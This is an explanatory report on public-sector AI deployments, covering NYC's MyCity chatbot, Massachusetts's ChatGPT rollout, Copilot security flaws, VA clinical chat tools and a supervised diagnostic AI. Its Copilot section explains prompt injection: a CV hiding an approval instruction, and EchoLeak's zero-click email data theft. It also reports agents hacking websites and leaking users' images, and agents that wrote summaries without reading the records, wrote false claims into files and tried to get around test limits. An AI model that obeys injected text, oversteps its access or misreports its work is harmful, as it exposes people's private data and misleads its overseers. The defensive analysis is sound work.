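Adams defended MyCity by saying that users always find the faults in new technology. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. He was partly right. Few developers would think to test whether typing "nyc" in lower case changes an answer, or to ask whether a restaurant may serve cheese that a rat has nibbled. MyCity answered that it may, as long as the owner informs the customers. Reporters and their readers did much of this testing for free.

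But it did not take thousands of users to find MyCity's most serious errors. Vouchers, cash and tips are among the first subjects a housing or employment lawyer would raise. When Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC tried the chatbot, she quickly found more false answers, including that a landlord could lock out a tenant. The city could have asked people like her to test it before launch, but instead the errors became widely known five months afterwards. In 2025, users left 70 ratings on more than 2,200 questions. If that rate is typical, ordinary users did little to help find the errors.

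Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington told Offenhartz that the stakes are higher for public bodies because people place a different level of trust in government. New York's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had said at a panel in March 2024 that government must not lose that trust "even one time".

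Correction also comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer, and the person harmed may never have used the chatbot. A disclaimer warns the landlord or the employer, but it doesn't protect a tenant whose voucher the landlord refuses or a waiter who loses tips. The Markup couldn't establish whether anyone had acted on MyCity's false answers, so this harm is a serious risk but hasn't been documented.

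Privacy protections make it harder to find out who received wrong answers. New York said it would delete most of the chatbot's data within 30 days. America.gov does not keep users' messages or require an account, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. These are good protections, but they also mean the government can't contact a parent who received the wrong answer about hepatitis B. A public list of corrected answers, with dates, would at least let that parent check the answer they received.

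Launching a chatbot early is easiest to defend where mistakes, such as a link to the wrong form, do little harm and are easy to notice. It is much harder to defend for yes-or-no answers about law or medicine, which a deployer could hold back until specialists have tested them. Gounder similarly advises users to use America.gov for forms and deadlines and to take health questions to a health professional.

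The government plans to let people complete applications and renewals on America.gov from early 2027, including Medicare enrolment. If someone submitted an enrolment because of a wrong answer from the chatbot, correcting the answer the next morning would not undo it.

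## Office assistants for public employees: Massachusetts and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The public reads MyCity's and America.gov's answers directly, but an office assistant's answer goes first to a public employee, who can correct it before it affects anyone else. Massachusetts relies heavily on this check for the ChatGPT assistant it is giving to about 40,000 state employees. The check offers much less protection when an assistant can search an employee's mail and files, as Microsoft 365 Copilot can, because private information may leak before the employee has anything to read.

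### ChatGPT for 40,000 state employees

Governor Maura Healey announced the Massachusetts assistant on 13 February 2026, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. She presented the state as the first to adopt ChatGPT for its whole executive branch. Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls that an overstatement, because Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah had already built or bought similar tools for their employees.

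Government Technology's *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce* lists the assistant's main tasks as writing first drafts, doing research, translating and summarizing spreadsheets. Use is voluntary. The state does not use the assistant to decide who is eligible for a service, though a caseworker who relies on a faulty summary could still make a wrong decision. Staff may not use the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on state devices, so the assistant gives them a permitted alternative.

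The contract bars OpenAI from training its models on what employees type. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told Smith, a reporter for the news site CommonWealth Beacon, that OpenAI must also keep the data in Massachusetts. The state was preparing a separate workspace for health data covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. ChatGPT's memory feature may keep some details from earlier chats, such as an employee's role or preferences.

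Snyder calls the main rule for staff "human at the helm". Employees guide the tool, check what it writes and take responsibility for the result. They can't blame ChatGPT for a mistake, Snyder said in CBS News' *Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees*. The rule makes clear who is responsible for an error, but errors will still get through if staff don't notice them.

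Employees may also ignore such rules without anyone knowing. In Washington state, a reporter at the radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. Many of the documents written with AI lacked the label that the state's guidelines call for, according to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

Massachusetts will have trouble learning which answers its employees had to correct. Managers can't see their staff's prompts, and in *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* the state promises to review activity logs only when a legal or administrative process requires it. These limits protect staff from surveillance and probably make them more willing to use the tool. But if 30 caseworkers each correct the same mistake about a benefit rule, each may assume it happened only once. Every agency already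 has an AI lead, so the state could ask employees to forward bad answers to that person without anyone having to read their other chats.

The state began with a small pilot in real work settings, according to *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*. The first users were staff of the state's technology office, who are probably better than most at spotting a chatbot's mistakes and have little reason to ask it about child welfare or Medicaid. Government Technology lists security, privacy, ease of use, training and licensing among the state's criteria for comparing suppliers, but not accuracy on the state's own work.

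### The dispute over residents' data

Smith went back to state officials in October 2026 because of recent hacking by AI agents (*State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*). The state maintained that residents' data was safe, but advocates still had concerns.

By then OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website as well as Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Florida's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the agents also leaked ChatGPT users' images and posted them online. None of these incidents involved the Massachusetts workspace, but OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the state's data and still fail to keep that data secure.

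Snyder had told Smith earlier in the year that a leak "would be a public embarrassment" for OpenAI, and that the state regularly runs technical reviews to check that the contract's protections work. The risk of embarrassment is a real incentive, but OpenAI had the same incentive to prevent the other incidents. The reviews would be better evidence, but the state has been reluctant to release technical records. The Shoestring's *Massachusetts' AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) reports that the state withheld logs a reporter had requested, which could confirm how it handles sensitive data.

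Critics had raised other objections by April. State Representative Erika Uyterhoeven said the contract lacked clear privacy protections. Jonathan Cohn of the campaign group Progressive Massachusetts said the governor had not asked employees whether the tool would help them. The Shoestring also found that the state had listed at least 40 uses of AI, many of them separate from the ChatGPT assistant, and had withheld all details of 31. None of the other nine had a recorded privacy assessment, although some handled Social Security numbers or Medicaid data. A state spokesperson did not directly answer a question about the missing assessments, but said the procurement had been rigorous and the assistant ran in a secure, walled-off environment.

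One of the nine tools summarises phone calls about food benefits. The caseworker can edit the summary before saving it to the caller's record, so a person controls the final text here too. But the system doesn't keep the full transcript, so if the caseworker misses an error, nobody can later compare the summary with what the caller said. Keeping transcripts for a few weeks would make that check possible, but it would also mean storing more sensitive data.

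### Time saved in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania has published results from an earlier trial, in which 175 employees in 14 agencies used ChatGPT in 2024 for writing, research, summarising and technical support. WVIA reports that the administration put the time saved at about 95 minutes a day. IT Brew's *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* gives the equivalent weekly figure, roughly eight hours, and adds that 85% of participants had a positive experience. Some had trouble learning the tool or lacked time for training.

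IT Brew calls the time saved an estimate and mentions no timed tasks or comparison group, so the figure is closer to a self-report than to an observed saving. Someone may remember the memo that took ten minutes instead of an hour and forget the time spent correcting three others. Ninety-five minutes is about a fifth of a working day, so if that saving were typical, agencies should be able to see it in the number of cases they close or letters they answer.

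A staged rollout like the one in Massachusetts makes this inexpensive to measure. The state could randomly choose which employees get the assistant first, then compare their output and errors with those of colleagues still waiting for it. The comparison would have to cover whole tasks, including checking and correction. At Columbia's medical center, AI drafts made individual replies faster, but response times across all messages rose.

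Massachusetts pays about $4.3 million a year for the assistant, or roughly $108 per employee. If an hour of staff time costs $50 (an invented figure), the subscription pays for itself by saving about two hours per employee each year. A few serious errors could cost more than the subscription, so the error rate deserves at least as much attention as the time saved.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IT Brew that it is better to find inaccuracies in a pilot than after every employee has the tool. Pennsylvania expanded gradually, and about 3,000 employees were using generative AI by April 2026. New York moved faster. Sofi (2026) reports in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* that the state decided that month to expand its Gemini-based assistant from a 1,200-person pilot to more than 100,000 people, and that its announcement did not link to any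 terms on what Google may do with employees' prompts.

### Why an assistant can mistake a document for an order

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs, where it summarises material and drafts replies. It can fetch text from an employee's mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can send text there. This makes prompt injection a much more serious problem than it is with a plain chatbot, where the user chooses which text to paste in.

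This happens because the office's instructions, the employee's request and the contents of an email all reach the language model as one stream of text, so it has no dependable way to separate instructions it should follow from text it should only read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained this in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

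Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the application. The model may treat that sentence as part of the recruiter's request.

Databases once had a weakness that looks similar. Attackers could type a command into a web form, and the database would carry it out. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. They can't do the same for a language model, because it processes instructions and documents in the same way. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely removed, and that organisations should try to make attacks less likely and less damaging. If an office can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

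Makers can lower an attack's chance of success by training models to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking outside text as material to read. Blocking known phrases is much weaker, because attackers can always reword them. GPT-5.6 Sol showed 91% resistance in OpenAI's harder test. Even at that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 61% of the time.

The problem extends beyond one company's products. In January 2026, Massachusetts's security bulletin, *Cybersecurity Headlines*, reported that researchers had used prompt injection to get past the calendar privacy controls in Google's Gemini and expose private meeting data.

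### EchoLeak and the confidential emails

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an outsider could have used it to steal an organisation's sensitive data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee did nothing. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

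Microsoft said no attacker had obtained users' data, according to Windows Central, and the public vulnerability record from GCVE (2025) lists no exploitation. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that data could have been stolen, rather than of a known theft. A "human at the helm" rule would not have prevented a theft, because the attack did not depend on an employee reading or approving anything.

An ordinary launch test would also have missed EchoLeak. An office could have put thousands of normal emails through Copilot without seeing a problem. Specialists found the flaw by looking for ways to break in, and customers learned of it only in June 2025, about five months after Microsoft did.

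A different Copilot fault came to light in January 2026, when Copilot Chat, the product's question-and-answer tool, was found to be summarising emails that employees had labelled confidential. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that this happened even where organisations had set rules to keep such material away from automated systems. The fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and began releasing a fix in early February.

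This was an ordinary software fault, not an attack. The software that chooses what Copilot may read ignored the confidentiality labels, which would have happened even with a model that resisted every prompt injection. Microsoft told WFMD, a Maryland radio station, that users had written the emails themselves and that the emails were stored in those users' own folders. Employees could therefore see summaries of their own confidential messages, which is much less serious than an outsider obtaining them.

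Faulty code and prompt injection need different remedies. Programmers can correct faulty code completely, and a simple test can show whether they have. For example, an office could put a harmless email labeled confidential in each folder and ask Copilot about it after every update. In January 2026, testing only the inbox would have missed the fault. No comparable test can show that prompt injection is gone, because the next attacker may use different words.

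### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

An office has little control over how often a model follows malicious instructions, but it can decide what the assistant is able to read and do. An assistant that can't open the payroll files can't reveal them, even if a malicious email contains instructions to do so. If the software around the model blocks anything sent outside the government, the assistant can't forward a case file to a stranger there, even when the model generates the command to send it.

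The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says this kind of theft requires three conditions: the system can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. Most offices can't stop reading outside mail, so they have to restrict which private data the system can read or how it can send information out.

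| Task | What the assistant can reach | Worst likely result if a document fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a comment from the public | That comment only | A misleading summary |
| Draft a reply to a resident | The resident's letter and published guidance | A misleading draft |
| Find old messages about a case | The employee's mailbox, with no way to send anything out | Private details in an answer that only the employee sees |
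| Read and answer mail without approval | The mailbox and the power to send | Private details in a stranger's hands |

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. An office wouldn't let a stranger search its case files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. Ordinary code has to enforce this, because a model that has been fooled may not follow an instruction to be careful.

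The rule makes Copilot less useful, because much of its appeal is that it can read a new email, find the related files and write a reply in one step. Under the rule, the employee might have to read the email first and then ask for the files separately. The extra step is probably justified for child protection records but excessive for a question about parking permits.

Access limits can also fail, as they did in January 2026 when Copilot ignored confidentiality labels. An office is safer if it keeps its most sensitive files somewhere the assistant has no account, instead of relying on labels to protect files within its reach. The office should also log what the assistant opens and tries to send. David C notes that attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed actions may give an early warning.

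### Agents that read the files and do nothing

Restricting an assistant's access limits the damage if it is fooled, but doesn't make it do its job properly. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested what AI agents do when staff give them vague instructions, such as a request to look through some proposals. They built four folders of invented records: a city's budgeting round in which residents propose projects, a hospital's quarterly ward plan, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each folder contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision or gaps in the data, and they could check any solution against the records.

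Ten models worked through the folders in 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. The instructions let the agent choose what to do in most runs and told it to write a short summary of the files in the rest. Kozachek and Srivastava later added 600 runs with an instruction closer to what a busy manager might type. The table shows how often agents opened the main records, and how often they wrote something or at least set themselves a task.

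| Instruction | Read the records | Produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "Do what you want" | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" (nine of the models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

When given a vague instruction, agents usually read the files but left the work undone. Under the manager's wording, those nine models mentioned unfinished work in 59% of runs but worked on any of it in only 3.1%. In the summary task, half of the runs never opened the main records, even though most ended with a written summary. An employee who received such a summary might reasonably assume that the assistant had read the records.

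The test's design partly explains the undone work. The agents could not ask anyone questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they said they needed an instruction. In a real office, asking would often be right, so the 18.7% is too harsh a measure of usefulness. The models were also small or old by late 2026, and current ones may do considerably better.

Files contradicted the records in 1.4% of open-ended runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 accounted for about 24 of the roughly 25 cases. In its 60 runs with the manager's wording, its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on the unfinished tasks 87% of the time, far more than any other model, and wrote a file with a wrong figure or other false claim 35% of the time. The other nine models wrote no contradicting files in those runs, but most of them wrote almost nothing. An office that chose a model only for its low error count could get one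 that does almost no work.

St. Gallen faced a similar choice when it needed an assistant to advise applicants on admissions. Data protection rules and a preference for European open-weight models left two main candidates, Apertus-8B and Mistral-Small-2603. The university counted contradictions of the records, invalid actions, and attempts to get around the limits of the test environment as failures. It treated empty or generic files as less serious. Apertus produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in 52% it wrote only generic filler. The university chose and deployed Mistral because it wrote no filler or files that contradicted the records, and made the fewest attempts to get around the limits.

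The choice follows from the university's criteria, but the open-ended runs are weak evidence of Mistral's accuracy. Mistral produced output in only about 6 of 180 runs, and even if all six results were correct, its true error rate could be nearly 40%. An admissions assistant will also mostly get specific questions. To find out how often Mistral misstates an entry requirement, the university would need to test it on real applicants' questions and have admissions staff mark the answers.

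A small office could afford the test, since running one model on one folder 60 times costs about $3 and takes roughly two hours. Kozachek and Srivastava recommend using a redacted copy of a folder the team already works in, because a model's behaviour in a nearly empty test folder poorly predicted whether it would read real records. Staff would first have to mark the unfinished work and its correct solutions. If the copy still contained residents' details, they would also have to protect it as carefully as the originals.

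## US veterans' hospitals: general chat tools in clinical care

Like Massachusetts, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military, relies on an employee to read what the chatbot wrote and take responsibility for it. In a hospital, though, the text may go into a patient's medical record, where other clinicians will rely on it for years.

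In June 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reported that VA had given clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools without the safeguards it required for a specialised tool that did similar work. The inspectors identified a risk to patients but documented no cases of harm. Any such case would have been very hard to find from VA's records.

### What the inspectors could count

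VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA lets staff use both with patients' information. A clinician can paste in the transcript of an appointment, ask for a visit note, and copy the result into the patient's record.

Two employees had built an app for colleagues to share their prompts. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and judged 79 of them (59%) to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising, and 6 for something else. This shows that staff were using the tools for clinical work, but not that 59% of all chats were clinical, because people choose which prompts to share and some prompts may be used far more than others.

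Nobody could measure how widely staff used the tools in patient care. The inspectors counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on an internal discussion site about VA GPT, and 4,835 on a second site about AI. Some people probably visited both, and an active user may never have entered a patient's details into a chat tool. Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) gives a figure of more than 50,000 staff, but that covers all the department's commercial AI products, including a grammar checker and a programming assistant.

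Without a count of clinical uses, VA can't estimate how many bad notes to expect, even if it borrows an error rate from elsewhere. VA OIG cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a 1.5% hallucination rate in AI-written clinical documentation. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, so the major hallucination rate was about 0.66%. If that rate applies to sentences and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one major hallucination. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower that figure. The study also found that 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information were missing from the output, and the researchers considered 17% of these omissions major.

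VA's own rates could be better or worse. The inspectors read policies, messages and minutes and interviewed leaders, but did not test either tool. VA had not tested the prompts. It gave staff general training and tips on writing prompts, but did not review the ones they shared.

If a shared prompt asks for a very short summary and the model leaves out allergies as a result, every colleague who copies the prompt may get the same omission. Testing all 79 clinical prompts on 300 cases each, at ten minutes a case, would take 3,950 hours. If VA approved ten prompts and asked staff to use those, the same test would take 500 hours. Finding no major errors in a prompt's 300 cases would suggest that its rate of major errors on similar cases is below about 1%.

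The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, but with standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the originals.

### How a federal use becomes high-impact

The safeguards in dispute come from memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. Under the memo, an AI use is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their health. Because the category applies to each use of a tool, the same chat tool can be high-impact when it helps choose a treatment but not when it shortens a newsletter.

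OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An official who thinks such a use doesn't meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA's 2025 inventory lists 215 high-impact uses and 152 others, with none in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". VA apparently never presumed that clinical use of the chat tools was high-impact, so nobody had to explain in writing why it was exempt.

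Seven safeguards follow from the high-impact label:

| Safeguard | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Describe the purpose, data, costs and likely effects; have someone outside the development team review this, and an official sign it |
| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review, to detect changes in the system or its use |
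| Training | Train staff periodically on the particular tool and how they use it |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Remedies | Offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency must still do the testing when a supplier keeps its model private. OMB tells the agency to send questions to the service and observe the answers, or to give the supplier test data and obtain the results.

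Agencies had a year, until early April 2026, to document these safeguards, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The inspectors finished collecting evidence in February, before that deadline. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. Copilot Chat could hardly qualify as a limited pilot, because VA provides it to all staff.

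### Why VA treated its AI scribe differently

VA's Ambient AI Scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the note. The department classed it as high-impact in 2025 and applied the corresponding safeguards, even though it was still being piloted. A clinician who pastes a transcript into VA GPT and asks for a note gets much the same result without those safeguards.

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. They also wanted staff to get the tools quickly, and considered some safeguards impractical. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

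VA OIG rejects the comparison with a search engine because a chat tool produces new statements about a particular patient instead of linking to pages that somebody else wrote. The comparison is reasonable when a doctor asks for general information and then checks it, but 73 of the 79 clinical prompts were for writing notes or summarising. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so their information was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat, which gives it access to current guidance but also exposes it to prompt injection from web pages.

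VA also requires human oversight of the scribe, so a clinician's responsibility for the final note can't explain why VA treats the chat tools differently. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB also counts the risks from AI that only informs a decision and from AI used for work its makers did not intend. One VA leader acknowledged that the chat tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions", which makes a check on their clinical use more necessary.

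The leader who wanted to push risk management down to lower levels had some support from OMB, which asks agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles. But OMB tells them to let "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept AI risks. A hospital manager could do this for a whole department after seeing test results, whereas a doctor between appointments can only check the note on the screen.

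VA has a better argument in the words "principal basis". If a doctor has already made the diagnosis and asks the tool to tidy up the wording, the output isn't the principal basis for anything. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without meeting the definition of high-impact AI. A summary that a doctor reads in place of a long chart is harder to exempt, because the doctor may base treatment decisions on it. VA could therefore apply the safeguards to chart summaries and notes but not to newsletters. VA OIG similarly recommends that VA evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for clinical use of the chat tools, and doesn't demand that VA class the whole product as high-impact.

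The high-impact label can lead to useful evidence. Military Times describes another VA tool with this label, which fills in parts of a form about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. VA reports that the tool was 98.12% accurate and had helped with more than 181,000 forms, saving about 18 minutes on each. If the accuracy figure counts whole forms, roughly 3,400 contained errors. That is a substantial number, but VA has no accuracy figure at all for notes written with VA GPT.

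But the label doesn't guarantee such evidence. VA's inventory describes some tools in more detail than others, and Brookings found similar gaps across the government. VA press secretary Quinn Slaven told Military Times that the department continuously monitors its deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any that can't comply.

### Whether clinicians catch errors in a draft

After the inspectors' first warning in January 2026, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. VA's Maryland hospitals gave almost the same statement to WMAR-2 News for its report *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*. The station then asked whether clinicians had to verify AI-written text before using it in records or decisions, but got no answer. VA has published no measure of how many errors its clinicians catch.

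Clinicians do seem to reject many poor drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker for AI-drafted replies to patients. The checker found about 270 errors per 1,000 drafts that clinicians used, compared with about 690 per 1,000 that they did not use. But the errors in the used drafts were more often subtle mistakes in clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent help. Clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending the replies.

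Omissions are hard to spot in chart summaries, and they are also common in AI-drafted replies. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions, ran too long, or included inaccurate details that a physician would have to find and remove.

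How doctors correct a chatbot's draft can also affect its accuracy. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine ophthalmologists answering 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote from scratch, edited a model's draft directly, or told the model what to change. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing but introduced errors. This is relevant to VA's tools because a chat window makes it very easy to ask for another version instead of correcting the text by hand.

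Sharma and colleagues also saw automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest numbers on this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

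| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages don't apply directly to VA, because rating an image differs from checking a note and the study used no real AI, but they do show that guesses about human review can be too optimistic. In the earlier example of 10,000 chart summaries, 90 of them unsafe, clinicians who caught 80% of the unsafe summaries would miss 18, while those who caught only 45% would miss about 50.

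*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made participants much more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect advice made decisions less accurate than those made without AI. A tool that is usually right can therefore improve decisions on average while making its own mistakes harder to catch. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that showing reasons for the output doesn't reliably help.

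Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. Neither result supports assuming that a doctor using a model will combine the strengths of both.

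VA could use training to measure how well its clinicians catch errors in notes, without risk to patients. Suppose 50 clinicians each checked ten invented notes against their transcripts, and two of the ten contained a planted error. If they caught 60 of the 100 errors, the true detection rate would probably be between about 50% and 69%. It would be worth planting both omissions and false statements and reporting the two separately. The measured rate would probably be too high, because people check more carefully when they know they are being watched.

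### Why a missing label blocks an investigation

Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to penicillin, and investigators find an old note that wrongly lists no allergies. The doctor may have misheard the patient or copied an earlier note, or VA GPT may have generated the false statement and the doctor missed it. If the error came from VA GPT, other notes written with the same prompt may contain it too. The hospital then needs to find those patients, but it has no good way to do so unless the record shows which notes came from the tool.

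VA had no such labels. VA OIG's January memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Two small teams had led the work through an informal collaboration and introduced the chat tools without involving the National Center for Patient Safety. The centre's AI lead told inspectors of only one meeting about AI with the office that oversees one of the teams. Inspector General Cheryl Mason told WMAR-2 News that each clinician was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem.

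VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The VA OIG inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that no patient was harmed, because a report can involve AI without mentioning it. The form had no category for AI, and someone who reports a wrong dose may not know that a chat tool wrote the note. The rule of three would therefore give an upper limit of one in 60,000 only for reports that mention AI, not for all reports in which AI played a part. If 100 reports involved AI-written text and each had a 1% chance of mentioning it, the search would still find nothing 37% of the time.

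Reviewers couldn't reliably tell which notes AI had written by reading them afterwards. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals judged who had written replies to patients. They recognised 73% of the replies by GPT-3.5 but correctly identified only 50% of the doctors' replies. If 200 of 1,000 notes came from AI and reviewers were equally accurate, they would flag 146 of the AI notes and 400 of the others, so only about a quarter of the flagged notes would be AI-written. Newer models' writing may well be harder to recognise.

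Labelling AI-written text also matters when another AI tool later reads the chart. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written content to hospital records that predate language models, then had models summarise them. The additions changed the summaries, which picked up tentative diagnoses that nothing in the record supported, and standard quality measures did not detect this. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with the automated grader on 22. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens at VA, because the researchers created the AI content themselves. But it gives VA a reason to label AI-written text now, before years of notes build up.

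A useful label would record the tool and model version, the prompt, and the clinician who checked the text. Software that writes directly into the record can add these details automatically. Copying and pasting from a chat window loses them, so VA would have to either ask clinicians to tick a box, which busy people forget, or match notes against saved chats, which means keeping more sensitive data. A label would let investigators find related notes and compare their error rates with those of notes written without AI, but it can't prove that the tool caused an error, since the clinician may have introduced it while editing.

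### VA's response

VA OIG made three recommendations to VA's under secretary for health:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards used for tools such as the scribe.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to report AI-related events.

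The under secretary, John Bartrum, agreed with the second and third and, "in principle", with the first. The target date for all three is April 2027. VA plans to write guidance that calls for performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training specific to each use. The guidance would extend much of what the high-impact label requires to clinical use of the chat tools, whether or not VA applies the label.

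The plan also includes penalties for inappropriate use. These may discourage careless use, but they could also discourage clinicians from reporting AI-written errors in records. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events, which would reduce clinicians' fear of being punished.

Some changes began before the final report. VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre wrote staff material to accompany new AI products. It also planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise when AI has played a part in an incident. VA OIG's web page for the report still listed all three recommendations as open in mid-June 2026.

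Bartrum resigned within weeks of the report without explaining why (FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*). The acting successor, John Figueroa, told staff that VA would continue to adopt technologies such as the scribe (FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*). In September, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported that the department wanted an organisation-wide contract. Clinicians who get the scribe will have less reason to paste transcripts into VA GPT, so some note-writing could move to a tool that already has safeguards. The expansion would do little for clinicians who use the chat tools to summarise existing records, the purpose of 17 of the 79 clinical prompts.

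## Supervised and gradual launches in clinics

VA gave its chat tools to clinical staff with no way to count the errors. Three other health organisations tested their tools in real care while limiting the harm a bad answer could do. At a clinic in Boston, a physician watched every conversation between a chatbot and a patient. A chain of clinics in Nairobi had a model comment on clinicians' decisions, and the clinicians could then keep or change those decisions. A hospital in Brussels gave its assistant to 28 doctors before offering it to everyone.

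### A physician watching every chat

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. After tests with actors, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tried it with real patients in Boston between April and November 2025. The Lancet published the results in October 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. The study's preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the design in detail.

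AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with no extra medical training. Patients chatted with it from home up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. It asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and a summary.

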